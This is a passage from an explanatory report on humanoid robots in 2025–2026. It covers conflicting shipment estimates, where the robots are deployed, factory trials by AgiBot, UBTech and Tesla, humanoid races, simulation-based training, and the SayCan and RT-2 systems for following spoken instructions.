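Market research firms publish most of the shipment counts, and their totals differ widely. In the table, Counterpoint Research's figures come from its *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) and from Counterpoint Research (2026). IDC's figures come from its *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) and from Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). Omdia's estimate comes from TechNode (2026), and the last two estimates in the table come from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

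| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia | About 13,000 | – |
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | Over 18,000 | Nearly 25,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | – | 19,100 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (Chinese makers only) | – | Over 30,000 |

Counterpoint has since counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for the whole year.

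The firms agree more closely on the trend than on the number of robots shipped. Smart Analytics Global, Counterpoint and IDC put shipments in the first half of 2026 at between 3.7 and 5.3 times those of a year earlier. Shipments are therefore growing, although nobody outside the makers knows the exact number.

The totals may differ partly because the firms don't agree on what a humanoid is. AgiBot, a Shanghai company founded in 2023, sells full-size humanoids, half-size ones and two-armed machines on a wheeled base. CGTN (2026) reports that, by IDC's count, AgiBot led the market in 2025 with about 5,200 robots, of which only 1,300 were full-size. Its Hangzhou rival Unitree said it delivered more than 5,500 humanoids that year, not counting its wheeled two-armed robots, and suggested not adding different types together. Either company could fairly call itself the largest maker, depending on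 the definition.

Counts also differ because not every robot built is delivered to a customer. Unitree built more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025, about 1,000 more than it delivered. Some of the rest were probably in stock, in transit or in Unitree's own laboratories. Counterpoint gave Tesla nearly 5% of 2025 "installations", or about 800 robots, while Omdia credited it with a few hundred at most. Tesla had no outside customers for its humanoid, so a count of sales alone would have put it at zero. According to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), a Morgan Stanley forecast counts only sales, leaving out robots that makers build as prototypes, for trials before an order, or for their own use.

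Dealings between related companies also make shipment counts harder to interpret. AgiBot has invested in Botshare, a robot rental platform, and runs its own data factory. If AgiBot sells a robot to Botshare, a count may include it before anyone has rented it. A robot that AgiBot moves to its own data factory has no outside buyer, though it may be useful there.

Some shipment figures are estimates that analysts later correct. In January 2026 Omdia estimated Unitree's 2025 shipments at 4,200. Unitree then published its own figure, and by June Omdia had raised its estimate to over 5,000.

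Because the shipments mix robots of different sizes, the average price is also a poor guide to whether any particular robot has become cheaper. Koetsier reports that IDC's average fell in a year from around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026. But IDC's figures for the whole of 2025, about $440 million in revenue and 18,000 robots, give a lower average of about $24,400. The most likely explanation is that the share of cheap small robots varies from one half-year to the next.

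Makers shipped 13,000 to 18,000 humanoids in 2025, depending on the count, or 2% to 3% of the number of industrial robots that factories installed that year (600,000). All of those industrial robots went into automated production, while IDC attributes more than 85% of the humanoids to performances, education, data collection and guided tours. That leaves at most about 2,700 humanoids for all other uses, including factories and warehouses, or one for roughly every 220 industrial robots.

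### Stages, laboratories and data factories

Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026 shows a similar pattern. The robot counts below are its percentages multiplied by a total of 22,000.

| Use | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance, data production and research | Over 60% | Over 13,000 |
| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
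| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

Entertainment brought in 26% of humanoid robot industry revenue in 2025, more than any other use, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* (2026). Rental companies in China hire out AgiBot's half-size X2 for shows. A robot on stage can repeat a rehearsed routine, and the show can continue if it drops something.

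Unitree's G1, another small humanoid, is sold mainly for research and education. A university that buys one gets a body with motors, sensors and basic walking software, and its researchers typically write their own control policies for it. Such a sale is good evidence that the body is worth its price, but not that the robot can do a job, because researchers often buy it to find out how to make it do one.

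In data production, people teleoperate robots through tasks and record the movements, much as the operators did for *RoboDojo*. Leju Robotics, a maker in Shenzhen, has supplied its Kuavo humanoids to several data production centres. Whoever pays for the recordings expects future robots to learn enough from them to earn money. If that doesn't happen, the centres will have little reason to buy more robots. Data production, which prepares for work that humanoids can't yet do, accounted for 22% of the industry's revenue in 2025.

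Service robots greet visitors, answer questions and guide people around. AgiBot has placed 100 robots in Asda stores as shopping guides, where its X2 works more than ten hours a day, and more than 300 at a Chimelong theme park in Hengqin, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). Such long days among customers are a serious test of motors, batteries and balance, but hardly test the hands, since a guide can do most of its work without picking anything up. Robots from the Beijing maker Galbot are an exception. They work in pharmacies with the delivery company Meituan, presumably fetching medicines from shelves. That project has moved from a pilot to regular operation, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

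TechNode (2026), which reports the total of 19,100, puts "industrial and commercial applications" above 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier. This seems to contradict Counterpoint's breakdown, in which service, manufacturing and warehousing add up to only 37%. The two can be reconciled if "commercial" includes robots that companies hire for shows. In that case, it would be misleading to say that 70% of the humanoids shipped are doing industrial or service work.

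Humanoid shipments are shifting, but so far mostly toward shops and public venues. Koetsier reports that laboratories, classrooms, exhibitions and government data centres (probably sites that record training data) received about 69% of shipments in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8% a year earlier. In the third quarter, retail, theme parks and public places accounted for most of the growth. Ethan Qi, an associate director at Counterpoint, described deployments in industry and warehouses as still mainly experimental.

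In January 2026, Counterpoint expected logistics, manufacturing and the car industry to take 72% of new humanoids in 2027. Manufacturing and logistics together took 18% in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to quadruple in about a year to meet that forecast. By August, Counterpoint was predicting only that service and industrial uses would overtake entertainment, data and research within the next five years.

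### The bubble warning

Chan (2026) reports in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* that the Chinese government publicly warned of a possible bubble in humanoid robots in 2025 because commercial use lagged so far behind. China had more than 140 humanoid makers and over 330 models that year. If AgiBot and Unitree delivered about 10,700 of the 18,000 humanoids in IDC's count, the remaining Chinese makers shipped an average of around 50 each, or fewer if the count includes foreign makers, which is too few for most of them to survive on for long.

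Chan cites Morgan Stanley's finding that many of 2025's orders, worth more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million), came from state-owned enterprises, for places such as power plants and data centres, or for entertainment. A state-owned company may buy humanoids partly to support national policy, and could stop buying them if that policy changed. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the New America think tank, told Chan that most humanoids are performative rather than functional, and too expensive, fragile and dependent on structured surroundings.

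The largest makers have substantial revenue, and Unitree makes a profit. Its revenue rose from 393 million yuan in 2024 to 1.7 billion (about $250 million) in 2025, according to prospectus figures in China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that Unitree made a profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.82 billion in the first nine months of 2026, a margin of 21%. These figures cover more than humanoids. From 2023 to 2025, Unitree sold 33,294 four-legged robots and only 5,632 humanoids, nearly all of them in 2025.

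Unitree's profit suggests there is some demand for humanoids, but doesn't show that they can replace workers. In the first half of 2026, AgiBot's revenue was close to 2 billion yuan ($300 million), while Agility took in $174,362. It is currently far easier to make money from humanoids that perform, teach or collect data than from those that do warehouse work.

In Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), AgiBot's supply chain chief, Zhan Kun, described the main bottleneck as finding enough commercially viable uses rather than building enough robots. AgiBot took more than two years to build its first 5,000 robots and six months to build the next 10,000. It expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 in 2026. By Counterpoint's figures, it had shipped about 14,300 humanoids by the end of September, so it would need to ship more than 25,000 in the last three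 months to reach even the low end of that target, unless the target also includes its four-legged robots. Its humanoid shipments seem to have levelled off, at about 4,600 in the third quarter against an average of 4,850 in each of the previous two.

### Eight AgiBot robots on a tablet line

AgiBot's best-documented factory job is at a plant in Nanchang where Longcheer, a contract electronics manufacturer, makes tablet computers. In October 2025 Longcheer signed a framework order for the AgiBot G2, a humanoid on a wheeled base, and the two companies planned to put nearly 1,000 of them in Longcheer's factories, according to *China's startup ramps up application of humanoid robots* (Ma, 2025). A framework order usually sets terms for later purchases, so the order doesn't mean Longcheer has received 1,000 robots.

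From 23 to 28 June 2026, eight G2s worked on the line around the clock while AgiBot livestreamed the test. They loaded and unloaded tablets and moved them between stations, placing them to within 1 mm. That is five times as tight as the tolerance for Figure 02's sheet-metal panels, though tablets are smaller and lighter. Gasgoo's account from October describes the line as quality inspection, with checks of the tablets' audio, interfaces and radio emissions. The robots presumably put each tablet into test equipment, which did the measuring, and then took it out.

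If all eight robots ran for six full days, they worked 1,152 robot-hours, nearly as many as Figure 02 logged in its whole time at BMW. AgiBot livestreamed the test, which makes it much stronger evidence than an edited video, although AgiBot chose the job and reported the results.

The main published result is that the robots told good tablets from faulty ones with "a 100 percent success rate". This rate covers only sorting, so a robot could achieve it and still drop tablets, jam a tester or wait for a person to clear a tray. Suppose each robot moved one tablet every 20 seconds and succeeded in 99.9% of its moves. The eight robots would make 1,440 moves an hour and fail about 1.4 times an hour, or some 200 times in six days, even if they sorted every tablet correctly.

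Even for sorting, 100% accuracy means little without the number of tablets. A perfect record on 1,000 tablets can't rule out an error rate near 0.3%, because a robot with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes. The uncertainty is greater for faulty tablets, because there are fewer of them. If one tablet in 100 is faulty, 1,000 tablets include only about ten faulty ones, and a robot that misses a quarter of faulty tablets would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. The test equipment may also determine whether a tablet passes, in which case the robot only has to put it in the right tray.

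AgiBot's executives gave no cycle time, number of tablets or count of interventions when they described the test. Gasgoo reports that the robots kept to the factory's production pace but doesn't give that pace, so nobody can compare a G2's speed with that of a person or an ordinary arm. The job is much like feeding the milling machine, since the tablets are flat, stiff and identical within a model, and the testers stay in the same place. An industrial arm on a wheeled base might do it as well for less money.

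AgiBot reported that its first workstation took about four months to set up and that copies took one to two weeks each. The shorter set-up helps Longcheer, which can repeat a station many times, but it is weak evidence of generality because each copy does the same job. Integrators can also copy a conventional robot cell much faster than they can design one. The four-month figure is the better guide to how long a new job would take, and it is closer to the set-up time for traditional automation than to the time a worker needs to start a new job. If AgiBot set up its next unrelated job in four weeks, that would be much better evidence of progress than shipping another thousand robots.

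By October the G2s were operating on the inspection line, so the project seems to have moved beyond a trial. AgiBot expected to deliver more than 1,000 robots by the end of the year for chip production, car parts, logistics and commercial services, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*. Even if AgiBot meets that target, those robots will be a small fraction of its output.

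### UBTech's Walker S2 and the speed of a worker

UBTech, a publicly traded company in Shenzhen, has targeted factories for longer than most of its rivals. Its earlier Walker robots went to plants owned by BYD, Geely, Foxconn and others. The current model, the two-legged Walker S2, swaps its own batteries, so it can run almost continuously.

In January 2026, UBTech said that its Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker and that it aimed to reach 80% of human efficiency by 2027, according to MERICS's *UBTech*. The low estimate is fairly credible because a manufacturer has an incentive to overstate its robots' performance. It would be more useful if UBTech had tied it to particular tasks and explained whether "efficient" accounts for failed attempts as well as slow ones.

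A robot that works at half a person's speed can still be useful if it works longer hours. In a 20-hour day, it does ten worker-hours of work, slightly more than a person does in an eight-hour shift. At 80% of a person's speed, it does 16, the equivalent of two shifts. On a fixed-pace line where a part arrives every minute and a person needs the whole minute, a half-speed robot needs two, so the factory has to build a second station or slow the whole line down. Half speed is therefore more tolerable in jobs with a buffer, such as sorting parts overnight, than in jobs that feed a moving line.

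The orders are mostly for trials. Airbus agreed in 2026 to buy UBTech's Walker S2s for aircraft assembly but called the work an "early concept testing phase". Texas Instruments has bought some for its chip plants, but UBTech uses Texas Instruments components in its robots, so the purchase is weaker evidence of the Walker's usefulness than one from an unconnected buyer would be.

UBTech's management nevertheless raised its 2026 target for the Walker S series from between 2,000 and 3,000 robots to 5,000. Based on Counterpoint's market shares, UBTech shipped about 970 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year and about 3,200 in the third quarter alone. Although UBTech is the company best known for factory humanoids, its fastest growth seems to have come from companion robots. Infox.ru attributes the increase to a new series of lifelike robots for interacting with visitors. Gasgoo's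 *XiaoZhi Weekly News* had earlier reported more than 2,110 pre-orders for a "hyper-realistic" UBTech humanoid, probably from the same series.

### Tesla's Optimus

Tesla, by contrast, has an enormous factory but has shipped almost no humanoid robots. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Optimus was not yet in material use in Tesla's own factories, which should be the easiest places to start. Tesla controls the layout, the production schedule and the robot, so if Optimus could have saved money on some task, Tesla could have put it to work there without a customer contract.

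On 21 October 2026, Musk announced that "early production" of Optimus had begun in Fremont, California, and that shipments to customers should start in 2027 (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). Tesla had installed most of a line meant to make a million robots a year. Musk expected it to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate. The first customers are to use the robots for industrial work.

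A million humanoids a year would be 20 times the number that Counterpoint expects all makers to ship in 2026, and well above the 600,000 industrial robots that factories worldwide installed in 2025. It would also exceed IDC's forecast for the entire humanoid market in 2030, which IDC raised between April and September 2026 from 510,000 to more than 750,000. Unless these forecasts are far too low, the line will run below capacity for years.

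Hands may limit Optimus more than factory space does. Figure 02's weak point at BMW was its forearm, which drives the wrist, and MERICS lists dexterity and multifunctional hands among the problems UBTech still has to solve. Optimus will need good hands because Tesla plans to sell it first to industrial customers, who will mostly want it to handle objects, whereas a theme park humanoid can do without them.

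## Humanoid races and acrobatics

Humanoids have improved fastest at running, which does not require hands. In August 2026, the winner of the 100 metres at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing finished in 8.64 seconds, according to Beijing Review's *Autonomous athletes* (2026). The 2025 winner took 21.50 seconds, and Usain Bolt's world record is 9.58. Beijing has also held two half-marathons for humanoids, which are better evidence of capability than a sprint because each robot had to keep going for 21 km in public.

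### The half-marathons of 2025 and 2026

Twenty-one robots started the first race, on 19 April 2025. Six finished, according to Asia Times, but only four did so within the four-hour limit, according to Fortune's *China’s first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025). One robot fell at the starting line, and another's head came off. Teams could swap in a substitute robot for a time penalty, and one team used three robots, so a finishing time didn't always come from a single robot.

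The winner was Tiangong Ultra, a 1.8 m robot from the state-backed company X-Humanoid. Its official time was 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025). A year later an autonomous robot called Lightning, built by the phone maker Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The human world record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds.

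| | April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 21 robots | More than 100 teams |
| Finishers | 6, including 4 within the time limit | – |
| Winning time | 2:40:42 | 50:26 |
| Winner's average speed | 7.9 km/h | 25.1 km/h |
| Falls | Many, including one by the winner | At least two, including one by a Lightning near the finish |
| Battery changes | 3 by the winner | – |
| Steered by people | Nearly all | About 60% of teams |

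The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) compares the six finishers of 2025 with the 100 or more teams that entered in 2026, but these counts measure different things. The share of robots that finished would be a better measure of reliability than the winning time, which depends on one machine on one day.

The winning robots were also specialized for racing. X-Humanoid spent seven or eight months preparing for the 2025 race, during which it made its robot lighter, lengthened its legs and improved its cooling. Honor likewise gave Lightning long legs, modelled on those of elite runners.

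### How much people helped

In the 2025 race, most robots had an operator running alongside with a joystick, and some were on leashes. Tiangong Ultra followed a running man wearing a signalling device on his lower back, so a person chose its route too.

In 2026 about 40% of the teams used autonomous navigation, according to China Daily (2026), and the other 60 or so teams used remote control. The organisers multiplied the remote-controlled robots' times by 1.2. A remote-controlled Lightning crossed the line first in 48:19, as CGTN reported, but its adjusted time was 57:59, so the autonomous Lightning won. Going by these two runs, autonomous navigation slowed the robot by about two minutes, or 4%.

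The autonomous robots still had help. They ran in a separate lane along a fixed route, and the rules allowed people to intervene in four kinds of situation, according to *从能跑能跳到能干活,2026机器人半马释放产业升级信号* (Li, 2026). When a Lightning robot hit a barricade near the finish and fell, staff had to help it up.

Remote control also leaves more of the work to the robot in a race than in a kitchen. A racing operator with a joystick sets only speed and direction. Nobody could move a running robot's legs quickly enough to keep it upright, so the robot's own policy balances it whether or not a person is steering. A person who teleoperates a pair of robot hands does most of the skilled work, including finding the object and choosing the grip. The scoring at the 2026 Games was consistent with this difference. *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (Tao, 2026) reported that a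 single human intervention in the household contest put the whole run in the remote-control category and halved its weighting.

### Learning to run in simulation

System 0, the lowest layer of Figure's Helix 02, is an example of a learned balance controller. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes it as a neural network with 10 million parameters that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The network receives the state of the robot's joints and the motion of its body, and sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second. Figure hasn't published every detail, but the method is common.

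Engineers first build a simulated body by specifying the length and mass of each segment, how far each joint can turn and how hard each motor can push. A physics program then calculates how the body moves when the motors act and the feet touch the ground.

Next, the engineers write a reward, a score that the program calculates many times a second. A typical one is

r = exp(−a Σ(qᵢ − q̂ᵢ)²) + exp(−b(v − v̂)²) − k Σ τᵢ²

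where qᵢ is the angle of joint i, q̂ᵢ is the angle in the target motion, v is the robot's speed, v̂ is the target speed and τᵢ is the turning force of each motor. The numbers a, b and k set how much each term matters. The robot earns points for copying the motion and keeping to the speed, and loses points for effort. For its target motions, Figure used more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, converted to fit the robot's joints.

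At first the network's outputs are close to random, and the simulated robot falls over immediately. The training program repeatedly tries small random changes to the movements. If a change leads to a higher total reward than expected, the program adjusts the network to make that movement more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning, and Agility also uses it for Digit.

Learning this way takes an enormous number of attempts, so Figure ran more than 200,000 simulated environments in parallel. If each ran in real time, one hour of training would provide 200,000 hours of practice, or almost 23 years. Falls in simulation cause no damage, whereas a real robot would need repairs long before it learned to stand.

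No simulation matches the real robot exactly, so engineers vary the simulated world at random, a technique called domain randomization. One simulated robot might move on a slippery floor with a friction coefficient of 0.3, and another on a floor with a coefficient of 1. A third might have a torso 5% too heavy, and a fourth might receive each command 10 milliseconds late. The network doesn't receive these values, so it has to learn movements that work across the whole range. If the real robot falls within that range, the network can probably control it too.

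Finally, the engineers copy the network to the real robot and test it, usually with the robot in a harness at first. If the real robot falls when the simulated one didn't, they look for a difference between the two, such as a motor that weakens when hot. They add it to the simulation and train the network again.

Engineers choose the training reward, but they don't always foresee the movements it produces. X-Humanoid's smaller robot, Tien Kung Omni, won a 400-metre final at the Games with its hands raised near its face. Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) reports that the engineers started with a human-style arm swing. Training replaced this with the raised hands because swinging the arms fast overloads the shoulder motors and wastes energy.

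A policy of this kind can also react to a disturbance. In the 400 metres for large robots, a Tien Kung robot tripped over a rival lying on the track, recovered its balance and finished in 38.15 seconds (Sun, Tao and colleagues, *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?*, 2026). Robots usually react less during acrobatics. Figure points out that most humanoids that jump or dance replay preplanned motions with limited feedback.

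### Why the method suits walking better than handling objects

The contact between a foot and a road is fairly simple to simulate. The sole is stiff and the road barely gives, so the simulation needs only a few contact points and a friction coefficient μ. The foot doesn't slip as long as the sideways force is less than μ times the downward force. Domain randomization trains the controller on a range of friction values, so it can tolerate a small error in μ. If a foot lands 2 cm off target, the next step can correct for it. Figure also didn't have to simulate camera images, because System 0 doesn't use them.

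Folding a shirt is far harder to simulate. A square metre of cloth, modelled as a grid of points 1 cm apart, has about 10,000 points and 30,000 coordinates, while about 30 joint angles describe the posture of a typical humanoid. The cloth also touches itself, and how it slides depends on its weave and dampness. Cables, such as a car's wiring harness, are hard to model for similar reasons. Robot fingertips are often soft, so their grip changes with pressure and the surface they touch.

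Randomization can't make up for an effect that the model leaves out. The policy needs camera images to find the object, so the simulated images have to be realistic too. An error of a few millimetres can ruin the attempt, as with the panels at BMW and the tablets at Longcheer. The program also has to judge whether a shirt is properly folded, which is harder than checking whether a robot is upright.

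Simulation also works for some handling, especially of stiff objects with known shapes. In 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a cube to a requested position. But for much everyday handling, developers still rely on demonstrations recorded on real robots. Operators for *RoboDojo* produced about one hour of demonstrations per task. Figure's simulated robots could gather 200,000 hours of practice in the same time.

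According to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026), all five finalists in the 100 metres at the 2026 Games beat Bolt's time, while robots in the restaurant contest had to set a microwave timer to five minutes and lost points only if they were more than a minute out. The organisers presumably allowed this margin because they didn't expect robots to turn a dial as well as a person can.

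The relay combined running with a simple handling task. People's Daily Online's *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026) reports that only one team completed the race and reached the final, and that a team member named the baton exchange as one of the biggest challenges. Besides handling the baton, the robots had to meet at speed on a track 2.1 m wide without colliding.

### Moravec's observation

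In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so the parts of the brain that do this are highly refined, and people don't notice how much work those parts do. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and Moravec thought it might not be especially hard in itself.

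The half-marathons fit this observation only partly. Mobility was one of Moravec's two examples of what is hard for machines, and a machine has now run 21 km faster than any person ever has. The course included slopes, sharp bends, manhole covers and changes between hard and soft surfaces. But a one-year-old's mobility also includes crawling over cushions and getting down from a sofa, in rooms that nobody has mapped or cleared, and a road race tests little of that.

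Humanoid races and acrobatics fit Moravec's explanation less well. If older skills are harder for machines, moving on legs should be harder than using hands, because animals walked long before any had fingers that could hold a tool. But engineers have made much faster progress with running than with using hands. This is an imperfect test, since running on two legs also evolved fairly recently.

How easily a machine can practise a skill seems a better guide to how soon it will master it. A computer can play millions of games of checkers or simulate a robot taking millions of steps, but it can't yet simulate a wiring harness nearly as well. If this explanation is right, better simulators or much cheaper recordings of real work could bring rapid progress in handling objects too.

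### Batteries and heat

The energy E that a robot needs to cover a distance d is roughly

E = cmgd

where m is the robot's mass, g is gravitational acceleration and c is the cost of transport, a measure of how wastefully the robot moves. If batteries make up a fraction β of the robot's mass and store e joules per kilogram, its range is

d = βe/(cg)

If c is 0.5 and batteries storing 200 watt-hours (720,000 joules) per kilogram make up 15% of the robot's mass, its range is about 22 km, just enough for a half-marathon. A larger robot with the same proportions would get no further.

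Tiangong Ultra needed three battery changes, so each battery lasted about 40 minutes on average. By 2026 a change took under ten seconds, according to Humanoid.guide's *Lightning wins Beijing humanoid robot half-marathon in 50:26* (2026). At that speed, battery life matters less for a robot's total output, provided a person or machine is there to make the change.

Running the same distance faster takes about the same energy in less time, so it needs more power. With c at 0.5, a 55 kg robot would use about 590 watts at Tiangong Ultra's 2025 pace and 1,900 watts at Lightning's. Much of this turns into heat in the motors and gears. A motor's turning force is roughly proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings is proportional to the current squared, so a joint that pushes twice as hard heats up about four times as fast.

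In the 2025 race, one small robot overheated and gave off smoke, and some teams sprayed their robots with water. Lightning's liquid cooling system pumps more than four litres a minute. If the liquid is mostly water and warms by 5°C as it passes through the joints, it can carry away about 1,400 watts of heat. Humanoid.guide reports that cooling lowered joint temperatures from 70–80°C to about 60°C.

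An Honor engineer suggested that the racing technology's cooling system could have industrial uses. It could be useful in a warehouse, where robots may have to hold heavy boxes. Holding a box in place does no mechanical work on it, but the robot's motors usually draw current the whole time and heat up.

### Falls and wear

Tiangong Ultra fell when a battery failed, as Digit would if its motors lost power. Other falls came from collisions and lost balance. Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) reports that one robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds at the opening of the 2026 Games, then crashed hard just past the finish. A 55 kg robot moving at Lightning's average speed of 7 m/s has about 1,350 joules of kinetic energy, roughly as much as a Digit v5 would release by toppling over, which is a good reason to keep human runners in a separate lane.

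Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*, reported that X-Humanoid treats falling as normal in competition and trains its robots to get up again. That is sensible in a race, where a fall loses the robot a few seconds, but it wouldn't be enough in a warehouse with people nearby.

One race is also too short to measure how often a robot falls. Tiangong Ultra's single fall in 21 km is consistent with a long-run average between one fall every 4 km and one every 800 km. A robot that walked 10 km per weekday shift could therefore fall anywhere from more than twice a shift to about once every four months.

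Wear takes even longer to show. X-Humanoid added cushioning to protect Tiangong Ultra's soles and joints, but the race took only about 21,000 steps, assuming each covered a metre. A warehouse robot walking 10 km per shift in half-metre steps would take about 20,000 steps a day and five million a year.

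## Robots that follow instructions in words

An operator only has to give a racing robot a speed and a direction, but a robot that tidies a kitchen needs to be told which things to move, where they belong and in what order to move them. Most people would find it easiest to explain this in words. Language models already contain much of this information, because web text is full of descriptions of everyday tasks. But that text doesn't specify how far a particular robot should turn its elbow. Since 2022, researchers have tried several ways of connecting language models' knowledge of tasks to the control of a robot's movements.

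### SayCan's choice among stored skills

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, describe SayCan, a Google system for a one-armed robot on a mobile base. The robot had a library of learned skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". When a person made a request, SayCan chose one skill at a time, picking the one with the highest value of

p(ℓ | i) × p(c | s, ℓ)

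where i is the request, ℓ is the skill's description, s is the robot's current situation and c is successful completion.

The first factor comes from a language model and measures how useful the skill would be. In SayCan, the model calculates how likely each stored description is to be the next line of the plan. If a language model wrote its own plan for a spilled drink, it might recommend a vacuum cleaner that the robot doesn't have.

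The second factor comes from a value function, a network that estimates how likely the skill is to work at that moment. Google trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a completed skill and 0 for a failed one, so the expected reward in a given situation equals the chance of success.

Suppose someone has spilled a drink, no sponge is in view, and the robot has three skills. The scores in this example are made up.

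| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of working now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

Using the language model's scores alone, the robot would try to "pick up the sponge" and grasp at nothing. "Find a sponge" has the highest product, so the robot does that first. The website for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* shows a real case in which the value function changed the language model's choice this way. Once the robot has found the sponge, SayCan adds that step to the plan and scores every skill again. "Pick up the sponge" might now score 0.7 and 0.8, for a product of 0.56, the highest of any skill. The process repeats until "done" scores highest.

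Google tested SayCan on 101 requests in a mock kitchen, where it had trained the robot's skills, and then in a real office kitchen. A plan or a completed task counted as a success if two of three human judges agreed. In the mock kitchen, SayCan produced a valid plan for 84% of requests and the robot carried out 74%. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. The new surroundings hardly affected the planning but made it considerably harder for the robot to carry out the plans.

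Without the value function, the share of valid plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. The drop was largest, from 64% to 18%, for 11 requests that depended on the current state of the robot and its surroundings. A language model that receives only text cannot detect, for example, that the robot is already holding a can.

Good planning couldn't make up for weak skills. When the researchers added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only 33% of them. The robot also couldn't do anything outside its library of skills, and SayCan didn't separately check that a skill had worked before choosing the next one.

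### Movements written as text

Google's next robot policies did not use separate stored skills. RT-1, a network with 35 million parameters, turned camera images and an instruction directly into movements. It learned from demonstrations that Google had recorded on 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) used the same demonstrations but started from much larger vision-language models, which had already learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures.

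Such a model outputs text as small pieces called tokens. To make it control a robot, the researchers wrote movements as tokens too. Each movement in RT-2 is a row of eight whole numbers. One indicates whether the task is finished, three move the gripper, three turn it, and one sets how far it opens. The researchers divided the range of every number except the stop signal into 256 equal bins.

For example, if the gripper could move up to 10 cm to the left or right in one step, each bin would be about 0.8 mm wide, and a move of 3 cm to the right would fall into bin 166. During training, the network learns to output "166" after the image and the instruction, just as it learns to output the next word of a caption. Robot data made up about half to two-thirds of the training examples, depending on the version, and web data made up the rest. Mixing the two helped the network keep what it had learned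 from the web.

The researchers ran about 6,000 trials in all. The table compares RT-1 with the largest version of RT-2, which had 55 billion parameters.

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions from training | 92% | 91% |
| Unseen objects, easier cases | 31% | 70% |
| Unseen objects, harder cases | 43% | 62% |
| Average for unseen objects, backgrounds and places | 32% | 62% |
| New kinds of instruction | 17% | 60% |

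Starting from a web-trained model made no difference to RT-2's success on familiar tasks but nearly doubled it in unfamiliar conditions. The new instructions included "move apple to tree", where the tree was a picture, and requests in Spanish, German and French. The gains were uneven, and RT-2 succeeded in only 35% of trials on an office desk that looked very different from the kitchen. A version with 12 billion parameters succeeded in 40% of trials with the new instructions.

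RT-2 was also slow. The largest version ran on Google's servers and chose a movement one to three times a second. That is fast enough to move a can across a table but too slow to react when the can starts to slip.

### New combinations and new movements

One of the test instructions was "move coke can to taylor swift". The demonstrations contained no pictures of Taylor Swift, but they included many examples of moving one object near another. A robot that follows this instruction is using a movement it learned from the demonstrations with a new destination, which it can recognise because of the web data.

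Brohan and colleagues expected web training to give the robot new concepts but not new motions, and their results agreed. RT-2 did poorly at wiping with a towel, using tools, folding, and gripping an object by a particular part such as its handle. When the researchers asked which object would serve as an improvised hammer, a version of RT-2 chose a rock. Picking up the rock required only a familiar movement, but hammering with it would have required a new one, and web pages about hammers don't record the forces and timing of a blow.

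A smaller version, which had learned to push blocks around a table, failed in a similar way with unfamiliar objects. When an instruction mentioned a pen, it went to the pen, but the pen rolled off the table. The network had connected the word to the right object but had not learned how that object would move.

This matters for judging demonstrations because words are easy to combine. Ten kinds of movement and 1,000 object names make 10,000 instructions. A robot could follow thousands of instructions it had never been given before, and so score high on unfamiliar instructions, yet still be unable to wipe a table because it had learned no new physical skills since training.

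### Slow interpretation and fast movement

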